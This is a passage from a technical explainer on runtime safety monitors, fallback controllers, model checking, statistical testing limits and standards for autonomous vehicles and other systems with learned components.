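For the frozen camera, the difference between 30 violations and 20 is small enough that it could easily be due to chance if the two arms used different runs. With matched runs, the tester can count the runs in which only one arm failed. If only the full system failed in 12 runs and only the perfect detector failed in 2, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3 percent of the time.

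### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

In all the tests so far, a trip counts as safe if the car stays in its lane and hits nothing. A command can pass these checks and still stop the car from finishing its trip. For example, a faulty planner could keep an electric car on the motorway past the last charging station it can reach. No command would break a driving limit, but the car would run out of power.

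*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor for such faults. A mission consists of checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the car would be driving safely and could still complete the mission in each predicted state. If any state fails, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

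The tests injected faults into the planner's commands near checkpoints, restricted regions and points where fuel was short. Each method was tested on the same 108 simulated runs.

| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission check on the current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
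| Mission check on predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex detected none of the mission faults because it wasn't designed to detect them. Checks of the current state caught many, but usually too late to save the mission.

A higher detection rate did not always mean more completed missions. When looking one step ahead, the system detected 97 percent of the faults, but the car completed only 52 percent of its missions and fell back 17 times per run. When looking four steps ahead, the system detected 86 percent of the faults, and the car completed 72 percent of its missions with 5 fallbacks per run.

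Most of these commands came from a planner with hand-written rules. In a smaller test with a learned driving network, the car completed 28 percent of 36 missions without protection, 25 percent with Simplex and 75 percent with the mission monitor. Each figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, which is too little to explain the improvement from the mission monitor.

The study did not test a perfect detector, but its 30 remaining failures suggest that the fallback was at fault more often than detection. Driving safety failed in 24 of them, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Braking is a poor response to a command that would merely send the vehicle to the wrong place. It is better to reject the command, ask the planner for another route and keep the emergency fallback for immediate danger.

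### Checking the switching logic exhaustively

A test run shows what the decision module does when one fault starts at one moment. In model checking, a program explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the module's logic. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes using this method on a vehicle control system with a primary and a backup subsystem, in a project that involved BMW. The system's decision module, called the arbitration logic, chose between normal operation and three fallback modes, depending on which computer, communication link or power supply had failed.

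The model represented each computer as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and each step stood for 10 ms. A table from the safety requirements gave the correct mode after each failure or pair of failures. A program then searched for any sequence in which the logic failed to reach that mode in time. Each failure could begin at any step and last for any length of time, so no set of test runs could cover every case.

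With 42 failure states, there were 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 cases of one or two failures. The order of two failures counted because the correct mode could depend on which came first. Some early attempts ran out of memory or took many hours, so Fritzsch and colleagues limited the search to the first 70 steps (0.7 s), including 15 for start-up. The program then checked all the cases in about 30 hours on a 40-core machine.

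The search is complete within that limit, but it can't find an error that appears later. The delivery robot that returned control after a dwell time of 12.45 s would need 1,245 steps to reach that point. Each failure also happened only once per run, so the search would have missed the spikes on Qantas flight 72, both because they repeated and because they were 1.2 s apart. All the computers in the model took their steps at the same instant, while real ones take turns, and Fritzsch and colleagues warn that this difference could hide some faults.

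The invented car's four modes and nine permitted switches would make a much smaller model. Its designer could also shorten a 12 s timer to a few steps if no other rule depends on the exact time. But the result would cover only how the logic responds to the signals it receives. If the monitor gives a failed controller a healthy score, correct logic will keep that controller active.

### What 300 runs without a violation show

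A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If each run has probability p of a violation, n independent runs have none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 300 runs the limit is about 1 percent. A single violation in 300 runs would raise it to 1.6 percent.

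As with conformal thresholds, the limit holds only if the runs are independent and come from the conditions the designer cares about. The sidewalk robot had no violations in 4,000 simulated runs, which would put the violation rate below 0.075 percent, but the same one-period check failed on the physical robot.

Such tests are far too small to show that a controller meets aviation targets. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If each of the 300 runs lasted an hour, the limit of 1 percent would be ten million times too high. Showing that a controller meets the target by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

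Fault injection shortens testing because the tester doesn't have to wait for faults to occur. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, the system can mishandle at most one in a million of them to keep the resulting violations to one per billion hours. Showing this would take three million injected faults without a violation. At 12 minutes each, these tests would take 68 years on one rig or 25 days on 1,000 simulators. The result also depends on the assumed fault rate and on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones.

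Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs further. One method, splitting, suits failures that build up gradually. Suppose one run in 100 takes the car 0.2 m from the lane centre, one in 100 of those continues to 0.4 m, and one in 100 of those reaches 0.6 m and leaves the lane. The probability of leaving the lane is then one in a million, so ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce one case. Splitting saves the car's state whenever a run reaches 0.2 m, restarts many copies from there with fresh random noise, and does the same at 0.4 m. With 10,000 runs at each of the three stages, it could estimate the probability to within about 17 percent.

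Another method, importance sampling, injects rare faults more often than they really occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. For example, if a fault really occurs in one run in 10,000 but is injected in one in ten, each run with that fault would be weighted by 1/1,000. DriveFI's search applies no such weights, so it finds dangerous faults but does not estimate how often they cause harm.

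The decision module and the baseline are simple enough to verify, and a proof about them can cover every state in the model, including states that no simulation visits. The proof still depends on the model's accuracy, so tests on the real machine should concentrate on the proof's assumptions, such as the braking force and the steering's response time. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which testing finds failure modes and calibrates thresholds while verification provides the monitors and limits. They say that testing only a learned model's accuracy, or how much of the network the tests exercise, gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

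### What standards ask of a fallback

ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard closest to the Simplex architecture. It covers bounding the behaviour of complex aircraft functions while they run, and its 2021 edition describes a monitor that checks the unverified function and a switch that transfers control to a simpler recovery function. EASA has issued guidance on machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint process standard for airborne AI, ARP6983/ED-324, which *GURU* describes as still in development.

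*GURU* compares documents from aviation, space and nuclear power, and argues that they agree on five requirements:

- a validated reference makes the final decision
- an independent check covers every consequential action
- the system handles unfamiliar input and uncertainty explicitly
- a person can override the system
- the developer documents the whole life cycle.

This summary comes from a company whose product follows the same pattern. The documents it covers range from a proposed rule to research papers, so they don't form a single set of legal duties. The requirement for human override also needs interpretation, because nobody can take over within the 0.55 s that the hypothetical car has after a 10-degree steering error. A person could order a stop or approve the return of the learned controllers, but the failover has to be automatic.

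Fritzsch and colleagues explain that a driver-assistance system may shut down after a fault if the driver is supervising it, but must keep controlling the car for a time if the driver is allowed to look away. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, requires manufacturers to show that their design does this safely. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components.

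UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, specifies the fallback for automated lane keeping. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 s after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car slows down in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The UN's broader regulation and China's safety standard for automated driving also affect this manoeuvre, so a manufacturer has to check its fallback against the current text in each market.

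The hypothetical car's baseline controller brakes at exactly 4 m/s², but it must also steer correctly for the full 5 s the car takes to stop. A tester should therefore inject further faults during the manoeuvre. For example, the tester could blind a baseline sensor 2 s after braking begins, when the car is moving at 12 m/s and has 18 m left to travel.
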